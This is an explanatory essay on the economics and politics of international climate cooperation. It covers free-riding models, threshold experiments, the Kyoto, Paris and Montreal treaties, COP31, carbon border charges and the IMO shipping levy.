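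The same objection applies to a treaty that takes effect only if all ten countries ratify it. Under its terms, a country that refused to join would lose 40.5, but the other nine would then want to go ahead without it. This assumes that governments forgive whenever forgiving benefits them. A government that wants a reputation for carrying out its threats might behave differently.

Unequal size helps more. If five of the ten countries merge into one, the new country receives half the world's benefit from each unit, so it cuts 5 units in each of its five regions, or 25 in all. The five small countries still cut 1 unit each, which brings total abatement to 30 units without any treaty. The large country makes five-sixths of these cuts, although it is only half the world.

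In *Collective Action in an Asymmetric World*, Chen and Zeckhauser (2016) call the small countries' behaviour cheap riding, because they contribute something, but less than their share. They found the same pattern in pledges for the Paris conference, where larger countries promised more relative to their national income. Differences in income per person or vulnerability to climate change did not alter this. Pledges are only promises, but the finding fits the theory. China, the United States, India and the European Union produce more than half of all emissions, so the real situation is closer to a negotiation among a few large players than the example of 200 identical countries suggests.

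Payments between countries could also bring outsiders into the three-member treaty, but only if the original members are somehow bound to stay. A fourth country loses 1.5 by joining, while the existing members gain 2.5 each, so they can easily afford to compensate it. Once there are four members, however, any one of them could get 15.5 by leaving. Keeping all four would therefore take 62, and the treaty gives them only 56 to share.

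Payments between countries can achieve more when the countries differ, because a rich country that fears climate damage can pay for cheap cuts in a poor country that would not otherwise make them. Chen and Zeckhauser consider direct payments politically infeasible in most cases, though governments sometimes use indirect ones.

### Carbon leakage

In the model, outsiders cut 1 unit whatever the treaty members do, but real outsiders may respond by emitting more. If a carbon price makes steel more expensive to produce in one country, foreign steelmakers can take customers from its producers, and some of the emissions move abroad with the production. Economists call this carbon leakage. Most of their models also count a second effect: when some countries buy less coal and oil, world prices fall and other countries burn more.

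The leakage rate is the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home. For a group of rich countries acting together, most economic models estimate it at 5 to 25%. At those rates, cutting 100 tonnes at home lowers global emissions by 75 to 95 tonnes. Rates can be higher for heavily traded goods such as steel and aluminium.

Studies of the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, have found little sign that production moved away because of it. But the EU gave the most exposed industries many of their permits free, and for years the price was low, so these findings are weak evidence of what a high price would do without such protection.

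Leakage makes free riding somewhat worse. At a leakage rate of 20%, a country in the example gets 0.8 instead of 1 from each unit it cuts, so acting alone it cuts 0.8 units. Politicians who say that a carbon price merely sends emissions abroad are in effect claiming a leakage rate near 100%, which is far above the usual estimates.

### A cliff that everyone can see

In the example so far, damage rises smoothly, so one country's defection makes things only slightly worse. A known tipping point would change this. Suppose each of the ten countries loses an extra 100 unless total abatement reaches 120. If each cuts 12 units, the world just avoids the catastrophe, and every country gets 120 in benefits minus 72 in costs, or 48. A country that drops back to 1 unit saves 71.5 in costs but loses 11 in ordinary benefits and 100 from the catastrophe, so it is better off keeping its promise.

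That holds only while the others keep theirs. If the other nine cut 1 unit each, the tenth would have to cut 111, which would be ruinously expensive, so it cuts 1 as well. The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, like the townspeople's decision whether to march. Agreeing on a treaty is now much easier, because it only has to set a target of 12 units for each country. Barrett says that nature enforces the agreement in this case.

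However, the catastrophe has to be large enough. The ten countries together gain by avoiding it if it would cost each of them more than 2, but a single country will stick to its 12 units only if the catastrophe would cost it at least 60.5. If the cost is between those values, the prisoner's dilemma remains.

Suppose countries know only that the tipping point is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 180 units, which still averages 120. If all ten are cutting 12 units and one drops back to 1, the chance of catastrophe rises by 11/120, or about 9 percentage points. That country loses 11 in ordinary benefits and roughly another 9 in expected damage from the added risk, but it saves 71.5 by cutting less, so it defects. The others reason the same way, and total abatement falls to 10 units, which makes catastrophe certain. Acting together, they would have done best to cut 180 units and remove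 the risk.

Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not have this effect. If the loss could be anything from 50 to 150, countries that care only about the average loss will behave as if it were 100.

Climate change is much more like the uncertain version. Governments have agreed on limits of 1.5 and 2°C, but there is no scientific consensus that catastrophe begins at 2°C (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*). One well-known estimate puts the tipping point for the large polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air. The concentration is now above 420, so the world may already have passed the tipping point or may still be far from it.

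### Testing the theory on students

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, tested whether groups would avoid crossing a known threshold. Each player in a group of six started with €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, players kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they had a 90% chance of losing that money.

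Players would each take home €20 if everyone in their group paid €2 a round, but could expect only €4 if everyone paid nothing. Yet only five of the ten groups reached the target. Groups did worse when the probability of loss was 50% or 10%. The result at 10% is less surprising, because a player in a group that pays nothing can then expect to keep €36.

Barrett thinks the five groups failed mainly because the rules forbade players to communicate, whereas governments talk constantly. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a later version of the experiment, with rich and poor players, that supports him. Non-binding pledges greatly increased the chance of success because rich players could signal that they would make up for what the poor ones couldn't afford.

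In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. The students could communicate before buying: each proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution. They did not know that the experiment was about climate change.

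When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. In each of the two groups that failed, one student had bought far fewer chips than promised. When the threshold was still 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded.

The researchers then let a computerised spinning wheel choose the threshold, anywhere from 100 to 200, after the students had bought their chips. Twenty groups played this way, and for half of them the loss was also uncertain. Sixteen groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The other four had at most a 20% chance, and all four suffered the loss. On average, groups bought fewer than 80 chips, though buying all 200 would have been best for the group.

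Real uncertainty about tipping points might shrink as science improves, so the same researchers asked how far it would have to shrink. In theory, the answer depends on when a student gains by buying the last expensive chip. Skipping it saves €1 but gives up the €0.05 it would have paid back, a net gain of €0.95. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range w chips wide, skipping that chip also raises the chance of losing €15 by 1/w. Buying is worthwhile if 15/w is at least 0.95, so the range can be at most 15.8 chips wide.

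*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports results for five ranges, with ten groups in each.

| Where the threshold could be | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
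| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 range each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the 140–160 range, no group avoided it. These results are close to what the theory predicts. However, the first and last rows match the 2012 results so exactly that they probably come from the same groups.

If this carried over to climate change, scientists would have to locate a tipping point to within a few per cent to improve cooperation much. The estimate of the tipping point for the polar ice sheets is uncertain by more than 20% either side of its midpoint.

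A more realistic experiment had less bleak results. Hurlstone and colleagues had 240 people at an Australian university play ten rounds in groups of six. Some groups faced a threshold of exactly $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the groups with the uncertain threshold unexpectedly learned that the range had narrowed.

When groups knew the threshold, 90% raised at least $120. Only 30% did when the threshold stayed uncertain throughout, compared with 40% when the range narrowed to $84–156 and 70% when it narrowed to $108–132. Each condition had ten groups, so the difference between 70% and 30% could be due to chance. Even with the range narrowed to $108–132, only two groups raised the $132 that would have made them safe.

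Groups facing the full uncertainty still contributed $101 on average. The researchers calculate that purely self-interested players would have given about $11 and that the best total for the group was about $107, so these groups were cooperating almost fully. They remained in danger because, with such a wide range, removing all the risk would have cost more than it was worth to them.

Experiments with students can test whether people respond to incentives as the theory predicts, and on the whole they do, though they are more generous than it predicts. Predicting what a government will do from these experiments is much harder. Students spend their own money and find out within the hour whether disaster has struck, while a finance minister spends other people's money to prevent damage that will mostly come after the next election, and has to satisfy coal regions and coalition partners. Governments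 may also be less generous than students. Chen and Zeckhauser argue that the warm feeling people get from giving will rarely induce nations to contribute anywhere near enough.

With a threshold between 100 and 200, students in the 2012 experiment proposed 166 chips on average, pledged about 158 between them and bought 77. Most of their shortfall came from broken pledges, whereas governments have mainly fallen short by pledging too little. This may be because the students played for real only once, while a government has to face the same negotiators again a few years later and so has reason to promise only what it already expects to do.

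## How climate treaties work, and why the ozone treaty did better

Diplomats writing a treaty have to decide how much to ask of member countries and what other countries will lose by staying out. They chose very differently in the Kyoto Protocol, the Paris Agreement and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

| | Kyoto (1997) | Paris (2015) | Montreal (1987) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has obligations | 37 countries, mostly rich | Every member | Every member, with ten extra years for poorer ones |
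| Who sets the target | All governments together | Each government for itself | All governments together |
| If a country misses it | It owes the shortfall plus 30% in the next period | Other governments can criticise it | It gets help first, and can lose its rights under the treaty |
| If a country leaves | Nothing | Nothing | Members stop trading the banned chemicals with it |

### Kyoto's empty penalty

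At Kyoto, governments bargained over one another's targets, and each offered to cut more if others did too. According to the legal scholars Daniel Bodansky and Lavanya Rajamani, whom Harstad quotes, the United States accepted a 7% cut, much larger than it had wanted. The countries with targets promised that their emissions from 2008 to 2012 would average about 5% below 1990 levels. Poorer countries, including China and India, had no targets.

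A country that exceeded its target by 10 million tonnes in that period would have had to cut an extra 13 million tonnes in the next one, and could not have sold permits to other countries in the meantime. But governments had yet to negotiate the next period's targets. A country facing the penalty could hold out for a looser target that offset it, refuse any new target, or leave the treaty with a year's notice.

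Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17% above it. Its environment minister put the cost of complying at about C$14 billion. The government gave notice in December 2011 and withdrew a year later without paying anything. Harstad notes that seven of the original signatories declined to contribute to the protocol's second period. The amendment with the targets for that period came into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

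The countries that stayed in Kyoto all met their first targets, at least on paper. The collapse of heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc, most of which happened before the treaty existed, made this much easier, and several countries complied only by buying credits abroad. Kyoto was weak mainly because it covered too few emissions, not because members missed their targets. The main reason for this limited coverage was that the United States never ratified the treaty. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that bound rich countries but not poor ones. The Clinton administration signed the protocol anyway but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President Bush rejected it in March 2001.

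### Paris and the exit door

Under the Paris Agreement, every government must submit a pledge and renew it every five years, but it has no legal duty to achieve what it pledged. Each government also chooses the baseline year for its cuts. In the first round, Australia promised to cut emissions to 26–28% below 2005 levels and the EU to 40% below 1990 levels, so the two figures are hard to compare. Governments report their emissions, experts check the reports, and every five years a "global stocktake" compares collective progress with the temperature goals. The agreement's compliance committee may not punish anyone.

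Harstad argues that governments replaced a stricter treaty design with a looser one because developing countries' emissions grew. In the 1990s most of these countries emitted little, so a demanding treaty among rich countries made sense. Twenty years later several were major emitters, and their participation mattered more than strictness. In his model, weak pledges also need less enforcement, because a government gains little by breaking them.

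Leaving the Paris Agreement is almost as easy as leaving Kyoto was. Members could not give notice in the first three years after the agreement came into force, and they have to wait a year after giving it. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, gave notice on 4 November 2019, the first day the rules allowed, and took the country out a year later. President Biden began rejoining on his first day in office, and US membership resumed on 19 February 2021. Trump ordered a second exit on 20 January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026 (News, *US exit from Paris climate agreement takes effect*, 2026).

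That January his administration also decided to leave 66 international organisations, including the 1992 climate convention, according to The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026). The exit from the convention is due in 2027 (EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026)) and may be harder to reverse. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, and lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin without a new vote.

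The remaining members had no sanction to use against the United States, but none of them has left. Even Argentina, whose president shares many of Trump's views, has stayed in. This is as one would expect, because the treaty requires so little that a government gains almost nothing by leaving.

### What the ozone treaty had

Manufacturers used gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed in Montreal to halve CFC use by the end of the century. They soon agreed to phase CFCs out completely, with a 1996 deadline for rich countries. Every country in the United Nations has since joined the treaty.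 Production of ozone-destroying chemicals has fallen by about 99%, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

The United States had an overwhelming reason to act whatever other countries did, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been $1,363 billion, about 65 times the cost.

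In 2007, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared these figures with an economic model's estimate that Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion for a benefit of $12 billion. Both sets of numbers are shaky, because the agency counted deaths far into the future and many economists now think climate damage is much worse than the models of that time assumed. But even ten times the estimated benefit would not have covered Kyoto's estimated cost to the United States.

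DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, fought regulation for more than a decade before supporting international limits in 1986. On 4 March 1988 its chief executive was still telling senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Less than three weeks later, after a NASA-led panel reported that ozone was already thinning over populated regions, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

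The panel's report clearly affected the timing. Historians disagree about how much commercial motives mattered, but those motives certainly made the decision easier. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company was well placed to sell the more expensive substitutes once a treaty had created a market for them. It also preferred a treaty to a US law alone, which would have left its European competitors free to keep making CFCs.

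Other countries had less to gain from acting, so the treaty gave them two further reasons to join. The first was a trade rule. Members may not trade CFCs with outsiders, or import refrigerators and air conditioners that contain them. The rule has little effect on an outsider when few countries belong, but as more join, the outsider loses more of its customers and suppliers. Barrett argues that this turned joining into an assurance game, in which each country wants to join if enough others do. The second was a fund that the rich members set up in 1990 to pay poorer countries' extra costs. China and India had stayed out until then, and both joined within two years.

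Climate negotiators have far fewer advantages than ozone negotiators had. Around twenty companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, whereas fossil fuels supply about 80% of the world's energy and almost every firm and household burns them. Customs officers can stop refrigerators that contain CFCs, but a ban on everything made with fossil energy would end most trade and hurt treaty members so much that nobody would believe the threat. The availability of substitutes has changed most since the 1990s. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries now compete with fossil fuels in electricity and cars, though clean steel, cement and aviation fuel remain expensive.

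Montreal had all its advantages at once, so its success alone cannot show which mattered most. An amendment agreed in Kigali in 2016 provides a little more evidence. It commits countries to phasing down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. More than 160 countries have joined, including the United States. The benefits of cutting HFCs are spread across the world, like those of any other climate measure, but the industry is small, substitutes exist, and the fund and trade rules were already in place. It is too early to say how well countries will comply, since many poorer ones have barely started. Still, Kigali suggests that governments can agree to cut a greenhouse gas even when no country stands to gain as much for itself as the United States did in 1987.

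### One objection is enough

Montreal's members can also vote to speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers. If they fail to agree, a two-thirds majority can decide, and the decision binds every member. They have preferred to seek consensus, but a country that holds out knows the others could outvote it.

Governments never adopted a voting rule for the annual UN climate conference, known as the COP, largely because oil exporters resisted one in the 1990s, so they take substantive decisions by consensus. Any one of nearly 200 countries can therefore block agreement, as Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale* explains. In practice the conference president judges whether there is a consensus, and can occasionally ignore a lone objector, as Mexico's foreign minister did with Bolivia in 2010. The rule favours countries that are content with no decision,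 because the others have to offer them something or water down the text.

COP31 met in Antalya, Turkey, with Turkey as president and Australia in charge of the negotiations. The two countries wanted the conference to end with a cover decision, a political statement on the whole conference, which they called the Antalya Pact. At COP28 in Dubai in 2023, countries had agreed to transition away from fossil fuels, and an early draft of the pact repeated this. Later drafts dropped the words, and the last one referred to the Dubai decision without naming fossil fuels, according to allAfrica. That draft also proposed that electricity supply 35% of the energy people use by 2035, and promoted carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide from chimneys or the air.

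On 22 November, 44 hours behind schedule, the EU, the United Kingdom, Norway, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected it. The conference president, Murat Kurum, ruled that there was no consensus. According to Hindustan Times' *No deal*, this was the first summit since Copenhagen in 2009 to end without adopting its cover decision.

The parties disagree about who was to blame. The EU said in a joint declaration, summarised by Down To Earth, that the text risked going back on earlier promises and treated carbon capture as a substitute for cutting emissions. It refused to accept a weak outcome just because everyone could agree to it. Ireland's climate minister, who spoke for the EU, complained that oil states had "hijacked" the summit.

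Mohammad Ayoub of Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Arab Group, said countries should be free to choose among all available solutions according to their circumstances. According to Vasilopoulos in *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels*, the Saudi side also argued that Arab countries had produced less than 2% of historical emissions and that rich industrialised countries should bear most of the burden.

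Sources in the Turkish presidency told Hürriyet Daily News that they had offered three compromise texts. They said Saudi Arabia accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier COP decisions, and the EU then objected over trade. Their account and the EU's could both be true if the reference was the indirect one in the final draft. The trade passages mattered to the EU because developing countries were using them to attack its charge on carbon-intensive imports.

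Both camps claimed to speak for most of the world. More than 130 countries wanted the text to repeat the Dubai commitment, according to Hindustan Times. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, count more than 100 developing countries in groups that did not support what the EU wanted. They write for Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of rich countries, and rely on unnamed sources. Fewer than 200 countries take part in the process, so the two counts cannot both be right about the same question, but Chatterjee and Kung are describing a somewhat different demand, for a roadmap to carry out the transition. A vote would have settled how much support each side had. Negotiators postponed several agenda items until the following year, including one on how the conference takes decisions.

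Countries did agree on 36 agenda items, by the presidency's count. They settled the future of a fund that helps poorer countries adapt to climate change, adopted rules for international carbon markets and extended work on helping workers through the transition. However, they failed to extend their main work programme on mitigation, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*. The summit therefore made very little progress on emissions, and the pact would not have changed this much, because it would not have obliged any country to burn less coal, oil or gas.

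### Making it costly to stay out

If consensus cannot produce a strong treaty, countries that want one could form their own and penalise those that stay out. The economist William Nordhaus proposed this in 2015 and called it a climate club. Members would each set a carbon price at or above an agreed minimum and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, whether or not producing the goods causes emissions.

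In the earlier ten-country example, a country that leaves the full treaty gains 31.5. If each of the nine others imposes a tariff that costs it 3.5, the gain disappears. If a country left a four-country treaty, the tariff from each of the remaining three would need to cost it only 0.5, because that treaty requires less of its members.

Nordhaus found the same pattern when he simulated a world of 15 regions. Without tariffs, no club survived. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, tariffs of a few per cent brought in all or nearly all the regions. At $50, a 5% tariff was enough to achieve more than 90% of the possible gains from cooperation. At $100, participation was well short of universal even with a 10% tariff.

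Members would also have reason to carry out the threat. A country that punishes others by emitting more hurts itself, whereas a large importer can profit from a small tariff because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep its business. But Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate with their own tariffs, which is hard to believe of China or the United States. His tariff would also break world trade rules, as he acknowledged. The G7 countries founded a Climate Club in 2022, but it lacks the tariff that his proposal depended on.

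### The EU's border charge

The EU has come closest to putting a price on staying out of a climate agreement with its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), although CBAM's purpose is narrower. The Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) describes it as a way to prevent carbon leakage and encourage other countries to cut emissions. CBAM covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. It has applied since 1 January 2026, but importers will first pay in 2027, when they must buy certificates for their 2026 imports by 30 September.

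Each certificate covers one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, and its price follows the EU's own carbon market. In early October 2026 the price was €82.32, according to Lider's *Nova cijena ugljika već mijenja cijene robe, naplata tek 2027* (2026). If making a tonne of steel abroad releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide, the full charge would be about €165. If the steelmaker has already paid its own government €20 for each tonne of carbon dioxide, the importer deducts €40 and owes about €125. For now the importer owes much less, because the EU still gives its own steelmakers many of their permits free and allows importers a matching deduction. The EU plans to phase out both by the mid-2030s.

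The deduction gives exporting countries a reason to price carbon themselves, since the money then goes to their own treasuries instead of to Brussels. The EU already recognises carbon-pricing systems in China, India, South Korea and Turkey, among others (SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). This does not show that CBAM caused them, since several are older than the charge.

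On 1 December 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed to extend the carbon border levy to 417 more products, made largely of steel or aluminium, from January 2028. Without this change, a foreign firm could avoid the levy by turning its steel into simple parts before shipping it. The deal also targets "resource shuffling", in which a producer sends its cleanest steel to Europe and sells the rest elsewhere, reducing the charge without reducing emissions. Shah and Meijer (2026) report in *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* that the deal allows temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances". The governments and parliament still have to adopt the deal formally.

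The CBAM extension would raise the value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion a year, according to SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension*. The larger figure is roughly a tenth of EU imports. A country can therefore burn any amount of coal to light its own homes without paying anything at the European border, whereas Nordhaus's tariff would apply to all its exports. CBAM protects European industry from leakage, but it gives countries only a weak incentive to join a common effort.

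The EU's carbon border charge has nevertheless caused a great deal of resentment. The Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) describes repeated objections from India and South Africa that the EU is imposing its own carbon price on others without their consent. Many developing countries see this as unfair to economies that are still industrialising. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules also applied to countries outside the treaty, but governments had negotiated those rules together, and rich countries soon offered to pay poorer countries' costs of complying.

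### The shipping levy

International shipping produces nearly 3% of global emissions and seems a promising place for a common carbon price. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates it, already sets pollution rules that ports enforce on visiting ships, including ships from countries that have not signed them. A shipowner cannot avoid the rules by registering a ship in another country if it must still unload in Rotterdam or Singapore. The IMO can also adopt new rules by a two-thirds vote, so no single government has a veto.

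In April 2025 its members approved a draft called the Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. It would have applied to ships above 5,000 gross tonnes, which cause over 85% of shipping's emissions. The framework set two limits, one stricter than the other, on the emissions from each unit of energy a ship uses, and both would have tightened every year. A ship would have paid $100 for each tonne of emissions between the two limits and $380 for each tonne above the easier one. The money was meant to reward ships that used very clean fuel and to help poorer countries.

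Formal adoption was due in October 2025. The United States had no veto, but it threatened sanctions against countries that voted in favour, and members instead voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. It had threatened supporters of a carbon price with the kind of penalty that Nordhaus wanted club members to impose on outsiders.

When the IMO met again in London from 30 November to 4 December 2026, it did not hold the vote. Most countries still backed the core of the framework (World Resources Institute, *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs*, 2026). The United States and Saudi Arabia opposed any compulsory carbon price, and the United States proposed a voluntary reward scheme instead. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision, saying that division now would make the rules harder to implement later (Gao, *Global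 shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026). He has a point, since governments that lose a vote may not enforce the result in their ports. But when the IMO waits for unity instead of voting, it gives determined opponents much of the power to block decisions that they have at a COP.

Members did approve an outline for a new text, which is weaker than the framework. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the new text replaces the two limits with one, which would split in two at an unspecified date, and leaves the targets undecided. It also lets shipowners who miss their target invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into a fund. They could keep the returns, so some might profit from breaking the limit. The idea came from a group of countries that includes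 Saudi Arabia and Iraq.

Talks on the new text resume in April 2027, and another meeting follows in October. New rules normally take effect 16 months after adoption, so even if members agree that year, ships will not have to comply before 2030.

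## Whether free riding or domestic conflict explains which countries acted

Countries have together cut emissions too little, as they would if they were free riding. But they would also cut too little if coal companies could block every climate law, or if voters revolted whenever petrol became more expensive. To tell which explanation is right, researchers have to look at which countries acted, when, and what had changed just before, rather than at the size of the shortfall.

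The main alternative to the free-riding explanation is distributive conflict, a struggle within a country between those who gain and those who lose from a policy. Suppose a carbon tax would cost a country's coal and steel companies $2 billion a year and bring benefits of $3 billion to its 60 million other residents. The country as a whole gains, but each resident gets only $50 and may not notice, while the companies and their workers have a strong reason to fight the tax. A government that needs votes in coal regions will drop the tax, while one that relies on city voters and makers of wind turbines may pass it, and neither pays much attention to what other countries are doing.

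### The case against free riding

The best-known statement of this view is Aklin and Mildenberger's *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020). If free riding drove climate policy, they argue, governments would act only when others did, retreat when a major emitter left, and wait to start until a treaty had dealt with free riders. They reviewed policy data, archives and interviews with officials, and concluded that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do or whether such a treaty exists.

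The Nordic countries are an early example. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, Norway and Sweden in 1991 and Denmark in 1992, at least five years before the Kyoto Protocol. None of them could expect its own cuts to make a noticeable difference to its climate. The EU then passed the law creating its carbon market in October 2003, two and a half years after President Bush had rejected Kyoto and before anyone knew whether the protocol would come into force. The market opened in January 2005 without the United States, then the world's largest emitter.

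The European case is ambiguous because EU law bound each member state, and European courts could act against a government that ignored it. The member states had in effect solved the free-riding problem among themselves before they faced it with the rest of the world. The Nordic carbon taxes also show some concern about what other countries were doing. Sweden taxed carbon even though other countries did not, but in 1993 it cut the rate for manufacturers to a quarter of what households paid because it feared losing factories to countries without a tax.

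Aklin and Mildenberger also reinterpret three episodes that look like free riding. The most famous is the Byrd–Hagel resolution, in which the Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that exempted poorer countries, including China. Aklin and Mildenberger argue that the resolution mostly expressed domestic opposition. Robert Byrd, who co-sponsored it, represented West Virginia, a coal state, and the text also rejected any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, whatever China did. Senators who favoured climate action voted for it too, so the unanimous vote hid a range of motives. Later events give the domestic reading some support, because Republican opposition to climate policy did not soften after China made an emissions pledge under the Paris Agreement. On the other hand, the climate bill that the House of Representatives passed in 2009 included charges on imports from countries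 without comparable policies, which helped to win over members from industrial states. Those members were defending local factories, but their fears were partly about other countries' climate policies.

Canada ratified Kyoto in December 2002, after the United States had left. It changed course when Stephen Harper, a Conservative from oil-producing Alberta who had once called the protocol a socialist scheme, became prime minister in 2006. Nothing had happened abroad to explain the change. In 2010, though, his government copied the American target for 2020, a cut of 17% from 2005 levels, and said the two economies were too closely integrated for separate policies. This argument may have been an excuse for doing little, but a government worried about competition would also have matched the American target.

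In Australia, John Howard's government refused for years to ratify Kyoto, partly because the United States and large developing countries were not bound by targets. Kevin Rudd won the election of November 2007 and ratified on his first day in office, although the American and Chinese positions had not changed. This is strong evidence that domestic politics decided when Australia ratified, but weaker evidence that Australia was willing to bear a cost on its own, because its Kyoto target allowed emissions to rise by 8%.

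### What free-riding models predict

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, object that Aklin and Mildenberger tested the wrong predictions. Standard models of collective action do not imply that countries act only when others do, or that they do nothing without a treaty. Kennard and Schnakenberg therefore call evidence against those two claims "uninformative" about free riding.

The ten-country example from earlier shows why they are right about the models. Each country cut 1 unit without a treaty, and would have done so whatever the others did. The example becomes more realistic if further cuts are worth less once the world has already cut a lot. Suppose the value of another unit to each country starts at 2 and falls by 0.1 for every unit the world cuts. All ten countries still cut 1 unit each. If one of them then stops, the other nine each raise their cuts to about 1.05 units,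 together replacing almost half of what it withdrew. Under this model, Europe would do slightly more after the United States left, which is closer to what happened than the retreat that Aklin and Mildenberger looked for.

Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) replied in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* that nobody has yet produced evidence for free riding. Their original article had noted that free riding and distributive conflict often predict the same observations. Kennard and Schnakenberg's objection strengthens that point, because if free riding is compatible with countries that act alone as well as with countries that do nothing, then a list of which countries acted cannot support it either.

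The model also cannot explain what happened in Australia in November 2007. Global warming threatened Australians as much in December as in October, and cutting emissions cost the same, but the new government counted different people's gains and losses. An economist can put this into the model by giving the new government different costs and benefits, but then the explanation comes from domestic politics.

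The debate has been hard to settle because the two theories mostly answer different questions. Domestic conflict explains well why Sweden acted before Australia, or why Canada reversed course. Free-riding theory concerns how much governments do in total compared with what would be best for everyone, and it allows for considerable unilateral action. Chen and Zeckhauser expect a significant shortfall in the public good wherever voluntary arrangements must substitute for a central authority, so evidence that governments do something does not contradict their prediction.

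### Do larger countries charge more for carbon?

Free riding does make one prediction that distributive conflict does not, and it concerns the size of countries. A government that cares only about its own population ignores the damage its emissions do abroad. The more of the world's people live inside its borders, the more of the damage it counts. Hence, in the usual model:

a country's carbon price = its share of world population × the damage that one tonne does worldwide

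A government that cared about everyone would charge for the full damage from its country's carbon emissions, whatever the country's size. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues, 2022) derives this result for a wide range of costs and benefits, then checks it against actual carbon prices.

The table applies the formula to three rich countries. It uses the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate that a tonne does about $190 of damage and assumes, for simplicity, that the damage falls equally on everyone in the world. The last column gives the prices that Schmidt and colleagues report, averaged over all of a country's emissions, including those that no tax or permit scheme covers.

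| | Share of world population | Price if it counted only damage at home | Actual average price in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2% | $8 | $0.73 |
| Japan | 1.6% | $3 | $1.93 |
| Sweden | 0.13% | $0.24 | $67.40 |

The American and Swedish carbon prices rank in the opposite order from the one free riding predicts. On population alone, the American price should be about 33 times the Swedish one, but it was only about a hundredth as high. Sweden acted alone and charged far more than self-interest can explain, though still only about a third of the full damage. The United States charged less than even a purely selfish country should. Free riding cannot explain that, because a free rider still makes the cuts whose domestic benefits exceed their cost.

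Three countries could be exceptions, so Schmidt and colleagues looked at carbon prices in 195 countries, counting the price as zero where there was none. For each extra percentage point of world population, a country's carbon price was 22 cents lower on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.49). They also found no clear link between population and price when they left out China and India, looked only at Europe, or dropped the countries without a price. Among the 40 countries that had one, population still made no detectable difference after they took account of income, emissions per person, quality of government, dependence on fossil fuels, the size of industry, air pollution and expected climate damage.

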